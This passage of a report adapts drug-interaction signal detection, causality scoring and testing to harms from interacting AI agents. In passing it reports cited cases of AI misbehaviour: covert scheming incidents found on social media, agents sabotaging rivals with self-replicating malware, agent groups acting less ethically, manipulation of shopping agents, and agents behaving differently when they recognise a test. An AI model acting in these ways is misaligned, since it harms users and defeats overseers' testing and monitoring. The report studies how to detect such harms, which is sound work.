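Most of the weights count once per report, so the reporters' suspicions can easily outweigh the statistics. Ten reports marked "interacting" add 6.0 to the total, ten times as much as Ω. A law firm that filed hundreds of such reports could by itself push a drug combination to the top. Hult and colleagues suggest counting at most eight reports that mark the drugs as interacting.

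The model also mostly ignores reports in which the reporter did not suspect both drugs. In the earlier invented example, it would have counted ten of the 40 reports on terfenadine and ketoconazole.

### From 7.4 million combinations to three signals

| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Reports, after removing suspected duplicates | 13.6 million |
| Combinations of two drugs and a reaction | 7.4 million |
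| Combinations with 2 to 30 reports | 1.6 million |
| Top of the ranking | 50,000 |
| Serious, recent and reported from at least two countries | 40%, about 20,000 |
| Not already known, and not excluded for other reasons | 14%, about 7,000 |
| Reviewed by people | 691, covering 407 pairs of drugs |
| Studied in depth | 10 pairs |
| Published as signals | 3 pairs |

The limit of 30 reports was meant to favour early signals over well-known ones. To remove known interactions, the centre's software searched standard reference works for each pair. One of these, *Stockley's*, listed half of the combinations that had survived the earlier filters.

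Twenty-one pharmacists, doctors and data scientists then spent eight days reviewing what remained. After about two days they had reviewed 129 combinations without finding one worth studying in depth, so the centre added another filter. A combination now needed at least three written accounts or some weak support in a Swedish reference database. This cut the list to 6% of the original 50,000.

Of the 407 pairs, the reviewers closed 157 (39%) as already known and 232 for other reasons, such as weak evidence. They put eight on a watch list and sent the other ten for in-depth study. Three of those ten became the published signals, six were closed and one was added to the watch list.

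One published signal was muscle breakdown in patients taking the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin with ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots. It was based on only five reports, but they were detailed. Three of the patients had taken rosuvastatin for months or years without trouble before adding ticagrelor. Another signal was kidney injury with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and the blood-pressure drug enalapril, based on 16 reports. The last was a group of muscle and neurological problems with the psychiatric drug quetiapine and valproic acid, a treatment for epilepsy and bipolar disorder.

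The screen flagged the pair quetiapine and valproic acid separately for 50 different reactions, which also showed a weakness in the method. Hult and colleagues suggest that it may be better to screen each pair of drugs across all reactions at once. The same could be true of AI. If two agents define "deadline" differently, customers might complain about late presents, missed bookings and cancelled orders, and a reviewer would do better to see these complaints together.

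If all 21 reviewers worked all eight days, they spent a combined 168 working days on the first review, or 56 for each published signal. The in-depth studies took additional time.

### Why the yield was low

Three signals from 407 pairs is a yield of 0.7%. In *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017) give the comparable figures for single drugs in the same database. Between 2009 and 2013, when the centre selected combinations by statistical excess alone, 19 of 1,592 initial reviews led to a signal (1.2%). With vigiRank, a model that also considers how complete and recent the reports are and how many countries they come from, 6 of 194 did (3.1%).

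With so few signals, the gap between 0.7% and 1.2% could easily be chance. The comparison is also uneven, because Caster and colleagues looked only at drugs that had first appeared in the database within the previous five years. The interaction study also included older drugs, about which there is less left to discover, and aspirin appeared in its pairs more often than any other drug.

Still, Hult and colleagues have a convincing explanation for why interactions are harder. In every pair they studied in depth, at least one drug could cause the harm alone, so a reviewer has to rule out that drug as the sole cause. This takes details that many reports lack, such as which drug the patient started last. They therefore expect the internal databases of regulators and companies to be more useful than the public version of the American database, which contains less about each case. By the same reasoning,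 a marketplace with full transaction records would be more useful for AI than a public collection of news stories.

### What the filters threw away

The study could not measure how many real interactions it missed, because nobody reviewed the millions of combinations that the ranking and filters had excluded.

Hult and colleagues call the limit of 30 reports arbitrary and accept that it will miss some signals. It would have excluded cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, which had 1,084 reports of muscle breakdown.

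Two of the three published signals also passed the filters only by luck. Quetiapine and valproic acid were already known to interact, though doctors considered the combination well tolerated, so a filter that caught every known pair would have removed them. Another filter excluded reactions already listed for both drugs. Ciprofloxacin and enalapril can each cause kidney failure, so software that treated "renal failure" and "acute kidney injury" as the same harm would probably have removed this pair. That filter is also questionable for interactions, because two products that each cause a harm may still interact.

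Yet the filters were also too weak, since 39% of the pairs that reached a person were already known. Part of the reason may be that reporters are more likely to mention an interaction they have heard of, and the model gives their suspicions a lot of weight. But dropping those suspicions would remove useful evidence, because they helped to identify all three published signals. Other rankings also put many known problems near the top. *A discovery and verification approach to pharmacovigilance using electronic healthcare data* notes that unknown reactions tend to produce weaker signals and so rank lower.

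### A proposed ranking for AI

Nobody appears to have published a method for ranking suspected interactions between separately deployed AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that there is no standard classification for AI incidents, even those involving only one system. The scheme below is an untested proposal adapted from Uppsala's approach.

It would start with the combinations that Ω flags and rank them by five further criteria:

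- **Severity.** How bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it?
- **A traceable connection.** Do logs show that the two systems exchanged information, or that both used the same resource, such as a price feed? This replaces the shared enzyme.
- **Overlap in time.** Were both systems active in the same task, and did the harm follow their contact?
- **Independent reporters.** How many unconnected people or organisations noticed the harm?
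- **Growth.** Are reports rising faster than use of the two systems?

People should review the most serious harms regardless of how they rank. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes a list of serious medical events that reviewers examine regardless of the statistics. A similar list for AI might include deaths, serious injuries and the loss of essential services. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes rating each AI agent failure by severity, probability and exposure, and sending those in the two most severe classes to a person. This safeguard is necessary because multiplying severity by probability can give a rare disaster a low score. Exposure may also be unknown for a pair of systems run by different companies.

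If two systems share a resource, people should review the pair more closely, but that isn't enough to conclude that their interaction caused harm. In the earlier example, the agents shared a faulty checkout page, and that fault alone caused the duplicate orders.

A rise in incidents also needs to be compared with the growth in the material searched. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their users did not want, or showing related behaviour. They found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise, while the number of posts they selected from rose only 1.7-fold. Growing discussion of the subject therefore can't explain most of the increase, but growing use of AI agents might.

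The next table applies the criteria to two invented signals.

| | Lost receipts | Missed appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | A travel-booking agent and an expenses assistant | A clinic booking agent and a calendar assistant |
| Reports | 40, with 14.3 expected | 4, with 0.4 expected |
| Lower limit of Ω | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Severity | Small sums, usually recoverable | Delayed treatment |
| Connection | None in the logs | One sent the other the time of each appointment |
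| Overlap in time | Most receipts were missing before the assistant started | The wrong entry appeared minutes after the exchange |
| Reporters | 35 of the 40 work for one employer | Four patients of four clinics |
| Growth | In line with use | All in the past month, with steady use |

The lost receipts rank first by the lower limit of Ω, but the missed appointments rank first on the other five criteria. Four reports are very little evidence, and the growth in particular could be chance, but a reviewer could check four cases in an afternoon.

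Assigning numerical weights to the criteria would be premature. Strandell and colleagues learned theirs from hundreds of known interactions, but no such collection exists for AI systems. Until one does, it would be simpler to count how many criteria each signal meets and use Ω to break ties.

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) presents the system that ranks security incidents for Microsoft Defender users, along with experts' priority labels for 9,980 real incidents from 499 organisations. Researchers can use these labels to test other ways of ranking incidents. With similar labels for AI interactions, they could check whether a ranking agrees with experts' judgments, but not whether those judgments are right.

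Reviewers should also read a random sample of the signals the filters discard, to get some idea of what the scheme misses. But a small sample could turn up nothing even if the filters had discarded many real interactions. If reviewers checked 100 of 3,000 discarded signals and found no real interactions, about 3% of the discarded signals, or 90, could still be real.

### Who could do the reviewing

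Uppsala's reviewers could look up both drugs in public reference works, but someone reviewing the missed appointments would have no similar references. They would need to understand how the two products exchange data, how clinics schedule patients, and what conclusions the statistics can support. Few people know all three, so the review needs a small team.

Access is a bigger obstacle than expertise, because the clinic's supplier can't read the calendar assistant's logs. In a marketplace, the host could require both companies to open their records to a reviewer. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing an environment agree in advance on a joint response to data leaks, and such an agreement could also cover access for reviewers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for several independent bodies with the authority to investigate markets of interacting agents and to intervene.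 Without such an agreement or legal power, a reviewer may have only the customers' complaints as evidence.

Language models could do much of the reading. Shaffer Shane and colleagues began with 3.39 million posts. A cheap model told to keep anything borderline reduced them to 183,420, and a stronger model told to be conservative kept 895. Merging repeated accounts of the same incident left 698. This division of labour is sensible because nobody will see the relevant posts that the cheap model discards by mistake.

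On 52 test posts, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed more closely with the average of the two human reviewers' scores (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.70). This comparison somewhat favors the model, because averaging removes some of each reviewer's individual errors.

Judging causes is harder. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, gave four models 55 American cases, each with several suspected drugs, and asked how likely each drug was to have caused the harm. The best model matched the experts' verdict on 80% of 337 judgements, but always answering "unlikely" would have matched it on 61%. The same model did poorly on drugs that the experts rated "possible", and most interaction signals are likely to be similarly uncertain. Ha and colleagues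 conclude that models can help with preliminary triage but should not decide cases alone.

### Filters for systems that change within weeks

If a filter at Uppsala wrongly removes a pair of drugs, a later screen can still pick it up. Caster and colleagues describe a screening cycle that repeats about every six months, with in-depth reviews finished within 15 months of the initial screen. The molecules will be the same at the next screen, and more reports may have arrived.

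A signal of harm between AI systems may disappear before it gathers enough reports to qualify for review. Suppose a fault exists only between two particular versions of two agents, which are in use together for two weeks, and it generates one report a week. A filter that requires three written accounts will always remove it. By the next screening round, both companies may have replaced their agents and deleted the logs. The fault could still exist in the new versions, but the count of reports would restart at zero.

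Some of Uppsala's rules would therefore need changing. Its reviewers could close a case if one of the drugs had left the market, but they shouldn't close an AI case just because a version has been retired, since its successor may use the same model and message format. Uppsala also excluded combinations it had checked before. For AI, such an exclusion should lapse whenever either system changes, and so should any note that a known problem has been fixed. Recognising the same system again can also be difficult because, as *Distributional AGI Safety* points out, agents can be deleted and restarted, copied, or made to work through sub-agents.

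Looser filters give people more signals to review, and how much review is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. At Uppsala's rate of 56 working days per published signal, investigating why some expense receipts go missing would not be worthwhile, but investigating missed medical appointments could be. A monitoring body could therefore set strict filters for minor harms and looser ones for serious harms. It could also save both companies' logs as soon as a serious signal appears, before anyone reviews it.

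## Confirming an interaction and acting on it

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's signal on rosuvastatin and ticagrelor was credible largely because three patients had long tolerated rosuvastatin before they added ticagrelor. Rosuvastatin can cause muscle breakdown by itself, but a patient who has tolerated it for two years is unlikely to develop it just after adding a second drug unless the second drug contributed.

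### Which drug to stop

A doctor can test that suspicion by stopping only ticagrelor. Recovery then points to an interaction, while continuing damage points to rosuvastatin alone. Stopping rosuvastatin wouldn't separate the two explanations, because the muscles should recover whether it was acting alone or with ticagrelor. Hult and colleagues likewise argue that, to suggest an interaction, a withdrawal may need to involve only the added drug and not the one known to cause the harm.

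Doctors sometimes see this test in a patient. The case report *Reduced blood glucose levels by the combination of vadadustat* describes an elderly patient with kidney disease who was taking sitagliptin, a diabetes drug. The patient's blood sugar fell too low on vadadustat, a treatment for anaemia, and recovered when the patient stopped taking it and continued sitagliptin unchanged.

When the harm is severe, the test usually can't be run. *Severe Rhabdomyolysis and Acute Kidney Injury Following Rosuvastatin Reinitiation During Ticagrelor Therapy* (Alasgarli, Gasimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 66-year-old woman who had once taken 20 mg of rosuvastatin a day for three months without symptoms. Three years later, doctors fitted a stent in one of her heart arteries and prescribed 40 mg of rosuvastatin a day along with ticagrelor. About a month later, her muscles were breaking down and her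 kidneys were failing. The doctors stopped rosuvastatin, replaced ticagrelor with another drug, and put her on dialysis, and she recovered.

Stopping both drugs at once was the right treatment but a poor test of whether they had interacted. The patient's rosuvastatin dose was double what she had tolerated before, so she might have recovered if only rosuvastatin had been stopped, and her recovery can't show that ticagrelor contributed. Alasgarli and colleagues reasonably call the interaction a probable contributing factor rather than a proven cause.

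Many harms fade without any intervention, so the evidence is stronger if the harm also returns when the patient restarts the added drug. Nishida, Chrétien and colleagues (2026), in *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin*, describe an early case in which this happened by accident. A patient on a stable dose of the blood thinner warfarin started gemcitabine, a cancer drug given in cycles. Warfarin's effect rose promptly, fell during the rest period, rose again when gemcitabine resumed, and returned to its old level after the treatment ended. The doctors also reduced the warfarin dose during this time, which makes the result slightly less clear.

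Few doctors would restart a drug to see whether a patient bleeds again. Nishida and colleagues found 707 reports in the World Health Organization's database that named both drugs. Seventeen recorded that bleeding eased after the patient stopped gemcitabine, and none recorded that it returned after the patient restarted the drug.

### The Drug Interaction Probability Scale

Reviewers need a consistent way to weigh such details. Pharmacy Times' *DIPS* (2007), by the pharmacists John Horn and Philip Hansten, explains that the usual scale for judging single drugs was not designed for two drugs acting together. Their replacement, the Drug Interaction Probability Scale, has ten questions and distinguishes the "object" drug, whose effect changes (here rosuvastatin), from the "precipitant" drug, which changes it (here ticagrelor).

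The table lists the points as Wong reproduces them in *Pharmacoeconomics & Safe Medication Use*. Unknown answers score zero. The last column shows illustrative scores for the 66-year-old woman, which are not part of her case report.

| Question | Yes | No | This case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier credible reports? | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Does it fit what the precipitant drug is known to do? | +1 | −1 | +1 |
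| Does it fit what is known of the object drug? | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Does the timing fit? | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Did the harm ease after stopping only the precipitant drug? | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Did it return after restarting the precipitant drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Are there other reasonable causes? | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Did blood tests find a fitting level of the object drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there other objective evidence? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
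| Did the effect follow the precipitant drug's dose? | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Her total is 4, which counts as "possible" (2–4). A reviewer who didn't consider the doubled dose a reasonable alternative cause would give her 6, which is "probable" (5–8). "Highly probable" starts at 9, and a case can hardly reach that score unless someone has stopped and restarted the precipitant drug.

The first question makes new interactions harder to recognise, because an interaction that nobody has reported before scores two points less than a known one. The vadadustat report avoided the penalty by marking that question "not applicable", and reached a score of 5. The problem would be worse for AI, where nearly every interaction would be new. An adapted scale should probably add a point for earlier reports but not subtract one when there are none.

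An experiment can prove that ticagrelor raises the amount of rosuvastatin in the body, which the scale can't do. *Ticagrelor and Statins* (Rocca, Bigagli and Cerbai, 2024) describes a trial in which healthy volunteers took rosuvastatin once with ticagrelor and once with a placebo. Ticagrelor raised their exposure to rosuvastatin 2.6-fold, probably by blocking a protein that pumps the drug back into the gut. The signal was right even though doctors had first suspected a liver enzyme that doesn't break down rosuvastatin.

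### Ceftriaxone and lansoprazole

Case reports and statistical screens both depend on somebody choosing to report, so confirming an interaction requires data collected in another way. In *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions*, Lorberbaum, Sampson and colleagues (2016) checked one suspected drug interaction against three kinds of evidence.

Researchers first searched 1.8 million adverse-event reports for pairs of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover. A very long interval can lead to a fatal heart rhythm. Their top candidate was the antibiotic ceftriaxone taken with lansoprazole, which reduces stomach acid.

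They then examined 1.6 million heart tracings from 380,000 patients. Patients who took both drugs had longer intervals, by up to 12 milliseconds, and were 1.4 times as likely to exceed 500 milliseconds, a level doctors consider dangerous. Finally, in the laboratory, the two drugs together blocked a channel that heart cells use to recover between beats, at concentrations patients would have.

Lorberbaum and colleagues also tested a negative control, lansoprazole with cefuroxime, a related antibiotic. The reports contained no sign of an interaction between these two drugs, and neither the tracings nor the laboratory tests showed a significant effect.

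The three sources are persuasive together because they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Publicity might increase reports, but it can't lengthen a heartbeat. Even if patients who take both drugs are sicker, that can't affect cells in a dish. The study left open whether a slightly longer interval harms anyone.

*Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* (Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) looked for that harm in 13 Ontario hospitals. (This is a different Bai from the author of the thesis on atorvastatin.) All 31,152 patients received ceftriaxone with either lansoprazole or another drug of the same type. The last column compares the two groups after weighting patients to match them on age, hospital, severity of illness and other recorded factors.

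| Outcome in hospital | Lansoprazole (3,747 patients) | A similar drug (27,405 patients) | Adjusted difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.7 points (1.1–2.3) |
| Death from any cause | 19.9% | 10.1% | 7.4 points (6.1–8.8) |

If the difference in heart events is causal, the choice of acid drug caused a dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest in about one patient in 59. The difference in deaths is too large to be a believable effect of the interaction. Extra deaths outnumber extra heart events by more than four to one, so most of them can't have come through the suspected mechanism. Bai and colleagues accept that unrecorded differences between the patients may explain some of the gap. Before weighting, 9.3% of the lansoprazole group had already been in intensive care, compared with 1.9% of the others.

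Bai and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor would need to be linked to both lansoprazole and the heart events by a risk ratio of at least 3.7 to explain the result away, which they think is unlikely. This is somewhat reassuring, but the implausible death figures suggest that a strong hidden factor was present. Only eight of the 126 heart events in the lansoprazole group were recorded as dangerous rhythms, and the other 118 were cardiac arrests, which have many causes. Among patients who had not started in intensive care, the lansoprazole group was no more likely to be transferred there, which does not fit the main result, though Bai and colleagues point out that only patients who survive an arrest are moved.

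The cohort's largest weakness as evidence of an interaction is that every patient received ceftriaxone, so it can't show whether ceftriaxone mattered. The figures would look the same if lansoprazole were more dangerous than similar drugs with or without ceftriaxone. Testing this possibility would take two more groups, one on lansoprazole and one on a similar drug, neither receiving ceftriaxone. The heart tracings did include patients on each drug alone, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than either is separately.

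### Running the agents in four arms

With software, a tester can create all four groups. Take the shopping agent and the seller's agent suspected of causing duplicate orders, and suppose that both companies let a tester run them with fake money. Each group, or arm, handles the same kinds of order:

- **Neither:** a simple script orders through the seller's ordinary web form.
- **Shopping agent only:** the agent orders through the web form.
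- **Seller's agent only:** the script orders through the seller's agent.
- **Both:** the two agents deal with each other.

Suppose the true risks of a duplicate order are 0.001, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08. These invented figures match the shares of reports used earlier, but here they are risks per order, which reports can't provide. The number of runs needed follows in four steps:

1. The excess over the additive baseline is 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.051.
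2. A single run with failure risk p has a variance of p(1 − p). Over the four arms these add up to 0.0010 + 0.0196 + 0.0099 + 0.0736 = 0.1041.
3. To detect the excess 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error.
4. With n runs per arm, the standard error is √(0.1041 / n), so n = 2.8² × 0.1041 / 0.051², or about 314.

That makes 1,256 orders, which would take about an hour if each takes five minutes and the tester runs 100 at a time. On average, the test would produce 25 duplicates with both agents, six with only the shopping agent, and three with only the seller's agent. With neither agent, it would usually produce none. The formula is only approximate when failures are this rare, so a careful tester would check it by simulation and add some runs.

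The same data can support the two stricter tests described earlier. Showing that some orders fail with both agents but would not fail with either one alone takes about 324 runs per arm. Showing that some orders fail only when the two agents meet takes about 340, which is so few more that a tester might as well plan for this strictest test.

Testing for rarer harms takes more runs. If all four risks were a tenth as large, the test would need about 3,300 runs per arm. The tester can reduce the total by putting half of all runs in the arm with both agents, where the result varies most. In the original example, this cuts it from 1,256 runs to about 890, but choosing this split requires a good guess at the risks beforehand.

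The runs also have to use different orders. Repeating one order 314 times shows how often the agents fail on that order, which may be unusual. It is better to draw a few hundred orders from real records and put each through all four arms.

Logs allow an easier first test. A tester can restore the shopping agent as it was on the day of the complaint and feed it the messages the seller's agent sent. If it orders twice again, the tester can change one thing, such as the wording of a confirmation, and see whether the duplicate disappears. The tester can then undo the change to see whether the duplicate returns, much as a doctor might restart a drug to see whether a symptom returns, but without putting a patient at risk. The recorded messages are usable only until the restored agent sends a message that it didn't send the first time. After that, the recorded replies no longer fit, and the tester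 needs a live seller's agent.

### Agents alone and agents together

There appears to be no published four-arm test of two companies' agents. The closest experiments compare agents working alone with agents in groups that one experimenter controls.

Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did as a single agent. Testing only single agents would have missed that difference.

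A similar comparison could help show whether OpenAI's message board led agents to misbehave or attracted agents already inclined to. An experimenter could take agents that had behaved well alone and let them see a teammate cheat. If many of them then cheated too, it would be more plausible that the board led agents to misbehave.

Anderson also cites a more reassuring 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad ideas between agents was currently easy to mitigate. Anderson suspects that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. If so, a mild result in a simulation is weak evidence of safety.

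According to Anderson, Anthropic tested Claude agents with conflicting goals by putting them in one codebase and telling them to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to stop and shut down their rivals, and some sabotaged them with self-replicating malware. Each instruction was harmless by itself. An agent working alone has no rival to attack, so the best comparison would be a group of agents that all have the same instruction. That would separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of sharing a workspace.

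A group may also achieve more just because it does more work. In another Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, a coordinated group of agents searched code for security flaws, while independent agents each searched one section. The two approaches found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computing. A comparison that ignored computing could have made the group look more dangerous than it was. Anderson argues that coordination probably helps more in real attacks, where speed matters and one agent's discovery can guide another.

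### What a test can miss

The four-arm test requires access to both agents, which the tester often won't have. The shopping agent's operator can't inspect the seller's agent and may not be allowed to run hundreds of trial orders against it.

A joint test environment would avoid part of this problem. Each company could connect its agent to a shared sandbox over the internet, as it would to a real marketplace, without handing over its code or model. The marketplace could make this a condition of entry. There are few precedents, though. Anderson notes that developers' reports on new models contain almost no tests of agents interacting, apart from the simulated market Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. Testing agents in pairs would also miss harms that arise only when many agents interact. For the household-energy market, each arm of the experiment would have to be a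 whole simulated market, with the share of customers using agents varying between arms.

If the other company refuses, the tester can build a stand-in, but it may lack the behavior that causes the harm. If a stand-in for the seller's agent reproduced only half of the excess, the test with 314 runs per arm would detect the interaction about 35% of the time instead of 80%, and the tester would most likely conclude, wrongly, that there was no harmful interaction.

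Retired versions cause a similar problem. If the seller replaced its agent last week and the new one passes the test, the update may have fixed the fault, or the test may have left out a condition the fault needs. Companies that keep old versions for a few months could find out which by testing the old one. Where the old version is gone, reviewers have to judge from the recorded cases, much as doctors do.

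Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose an updated shopping agent causes fewer duplicates in the sandbox but more often notes in its reasoning that the orders look artificial. The agent may be safer, or it may be better at recognising tests, and we can't tell which from the failure rate alone. In an interaction test, either of the two agents might recognise the test and act more carefully than usual.

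One check is to compare test results with real transactions. If the pair produces duplicates in 8% of real transactions but only 3% of test orders, the test is missing something. For minor harms, a marketplace could also experiment on real orders by sending a random half of the shopping agent's orders to the seller's ordinary web form. This removes the problem of stand-ins and most of the problem of recognition. Such an experiment would be acceptable for duplicate orders that the marketplace refunds at once, provided customers had agreed to such trials, but not for missed medical appointments.

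### Choosing a response

Drug regulators often act before the evidence is complete. The Egyptian Drug Authority (EDA) added a warning about ticagrelor to rosuvastatin's label, although it said the exact mechanism was unknown. EDA's *Rosuvastatin* suggests that ticagrelor might slow the kidneys' removal of rosuvastatin, whereas the volunteer trial suggests that the interaction occurs in the gut. The warning was useful to doctors whichever explanation was right. Malaysia's regulator, NPRA, has also issued a safety alert about ticagrelor and statins.

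How much evidence is needed before acting depends largely on the drawbacks of the alternative. Bai and colleagues advise doctors to withhold lansoprazole from patients starting ceftriaxone, or switch them to a similar drug, until more studies are done. That advice is sensible despite the faults in their cohort, because the substitutes work about as well. *A Cautionary Tale of Combination Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (2025) discusses the same pair in children, for whom there were no published reports of harm. It suggests closer monitoring and says doctors could consider another acid-reducing drug. Only about three patients a month received both drugs at the children's hospital it examined, so the precaution would be a small burden.

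Ticagrelor and rosuvastatin are harder to give up because both protect people who have just had a heart attack. Rocca and colleagues suggest replacing ticagrelor with prasugrel for patients at particular risk, or lowering the statin dose and adding another cholesterol drug. A ban on the pair would also stop many people from taking a combination that does them no harm. In one study that Rocca and colleagues cite, four of 936 patients on ticagrelor had muscle breakdown within a year, and two of them died from it. All four were on high statin doses.

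The same reasoning can be put into numbers for the two agents. Suppose they handle 10,000 orders a day between them, the interaction (if real) causes 510 extra duplicates, and each costs €5 to put right. Blocking the pair would then save €2,550 a day. If blocking makes each order 10 cents more expensive, it costs €1,000 a day whether or not the interaction is real. It is worth doing if the chance that the interaction is real exceeds 1,000 / 2,550, or 39%. If each failure cost €500, a chance of 0.4% would be enough. (All these figures are invented.)

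This calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If a four-arm test takes an afternoon, it is better to test first when the harm is a duplicate order, and to block first and test afterwards when the harm might be a death.

The next table is a proposal for matching responses to evidence. No regulator has adopted it.

| Response | Evidence needed | Who could order it | Cost if the signal is false |
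|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A few detailed cases that survive review | Either company, the marketplace or a regulator | People learn to ignore warnings |
| Delay or extra check before payment | The same, plus a plausible mechanism | Each company for its own agent, or the marketplace for all | Slower orders |
| Block on the pair | A four-arm test, or harm that stopped when one agent was replaced | Either company, or the marketplace | Lost trade |
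| Suspension of one agent | Serious harm with several different partners | Its operator, the marketplace, or a regulator with legal power | Every user loses the agent |

A warning is the easiest response to order but also the easiest to ignore. Official advice against combining cerivastatin with gemfibrozil did not stop doctors from prescribing them together. *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes* (Ji, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors ignore over 90% of computer alerts about drug pairs that may lengthen the QT interval, because the software raises them indiscriminately. Some of the ignored alerts matter, since in one study the paper cites, the interval lengthened markedly in 29% of hospital admissions after doctors had overridden such alerts. A regulator that warns about every weak signal makes its warnings about strong signals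 less effective.

AI has an advantage here because a company can build a warning into the software. A shopping agent with a list of risky counterparts can refuse to deal with them or ask the customer first. Fatigue won't lead the agent to ignore the list, though a customer who has to approve each exception may still tire of the requests.

Either company can stop a harm that needs both agents by blocking the two from interacting, without the other's consent. This is useful because, as Reid and colleagues find, the available controls move further out of a single organisation's reach as its agents go from internal systems to shared marketplaces to the open internet. But a seller could abuse this power by blocking a rival's shopping agent and calling it a safety measure, so a marketplace should ask for the evidence and let the other company respond.

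Market-wide harms, by contrast, are hard for one operator to fix alone. If one operator makes its shopping agents wait a day before switching energy supplier, its customers miss the cheapest tariffs while everyone else's agents continue the cycle. No operator has much reason to go first, so the marketplace or an energy regulator has to impose the delay on all of them. The evidence for such a rule would have to come from market simulations, or from trying the delay in one region and comparing prices there with those in another, because pairwise tests can't supply it.

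Acting too late leaves people exposed to a harm that somebody already suspects, as terfenadine's users were for years. Acting too early has a less visible drawback. If the marketplace blocks a pair of agents on weak evidence, the reports stop, and nobody learns whether the suspected interaction was real. The block may then stay in place long after both companies have replaced them. A restriction should therefore name the versions it covers and set a date for retesting, which should move up if either company updates its agent.

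## Monitoring live behaviour without waiting for reports

A marketplace can review, test or block a pair of agents only after somebody notices and reports a harm. Some interaction harms have no signs that anyone would notice, so finding them requires monitoring large numbers of agents, whether or not anyone has complained.

### Harms that nobody reports

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a mock online store, then told a seller's agent to rewrite one product's description. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. In a real store, some customers would get a slightly worse or more expensive product than their agent would otherwise have chosen. Each would lose little, and none would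 have seen the original description, so few would have reason to complain.

Other losses build up too slowly for anyone to report. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes a study by a German research institute in the Fraunhofer network on the risks of interacting agents. One risk is that the quality of information gradually declines as agents learn from each other's outputs. If shopping agents rely on product reviews that other agents have written from earlier reviews, their advice might get slightly worse every month without any distinct failure for a user to report.

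People may also be unable to tell that several systems were involved. For example, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes credit agents that lower applicants' scores when they have little information about them. Each agent passes a check that it treats applicants with equal scores equally, but people with short credit histories get fewer loans than others who are just as likely to repay. A tester who compared the two groups would find this gap in any one of the agents, so it isn't an interaction harm. It would become one if each refusal also lowered the score that the next lender's agent saw. The applicant would then receive several refusals without knowing that the first had led to the others.

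### Watching the whole population

Reid and colleagues describe a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which an operator can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern those actions belong to. They recommend shared monitoring that combines data from all participants. A marketplace could run it, but methods for the open internet would have to work from partial data and are at an early stage.

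The table lists four instruments.

| Instrument | Input | Calculation | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated action | The time and type of each agent's actions | Compare surges with those that independent agents would produce | A warning that many agents are moving together | Agents also move together for good reasons |
| Price and bid screens | Competitors' prices or bids | Look for high prices, or for bids that move together | Pairs or groups to investigate | Honest competitors' bids also move together |
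| Joint information | Two agents' signals and the outcome of each transaction | Compare what both signals predict with what each predicts alone | The size of the joint effect, in bits | It needs many matched records |
| Probes inside models | The models' internal activity | Train a classifier on known cases | Agents to investigate | It needs access to each company's model |

Most of the evidence on these instruments comes from simulations, laboratory tests and markets without language models. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on language-model trading agents and found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

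### Many agents acting at once

Suppose that 100,000 shopping agents each have a 1% chance of switching energy supplier on any given day. On average, 1,000 switch. If they act independently, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total varies from day to day, is only about 31. If instead the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

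n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With n = 100,000, p = 0.01 and a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 31 to about 995. Days with 3,000 switches would then be unremarkable. Anyone comparing only two agents would need about a century of daily records to detect so weak a correlation, but it would be obvious in the marketplace's totals within weeks. (The figures are invented.)

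The calculation can't show why the agents moved together. A price cut will attract many customers at once, whether or not they use agents. A monitor can partly allow for this by comparing agents with human customers who saw the same prices. Financial economists use a similar tool, the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, to test whether investors crowd into the same shares more than chance and market-wide trends would explain. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied it to live trading by AI agents.

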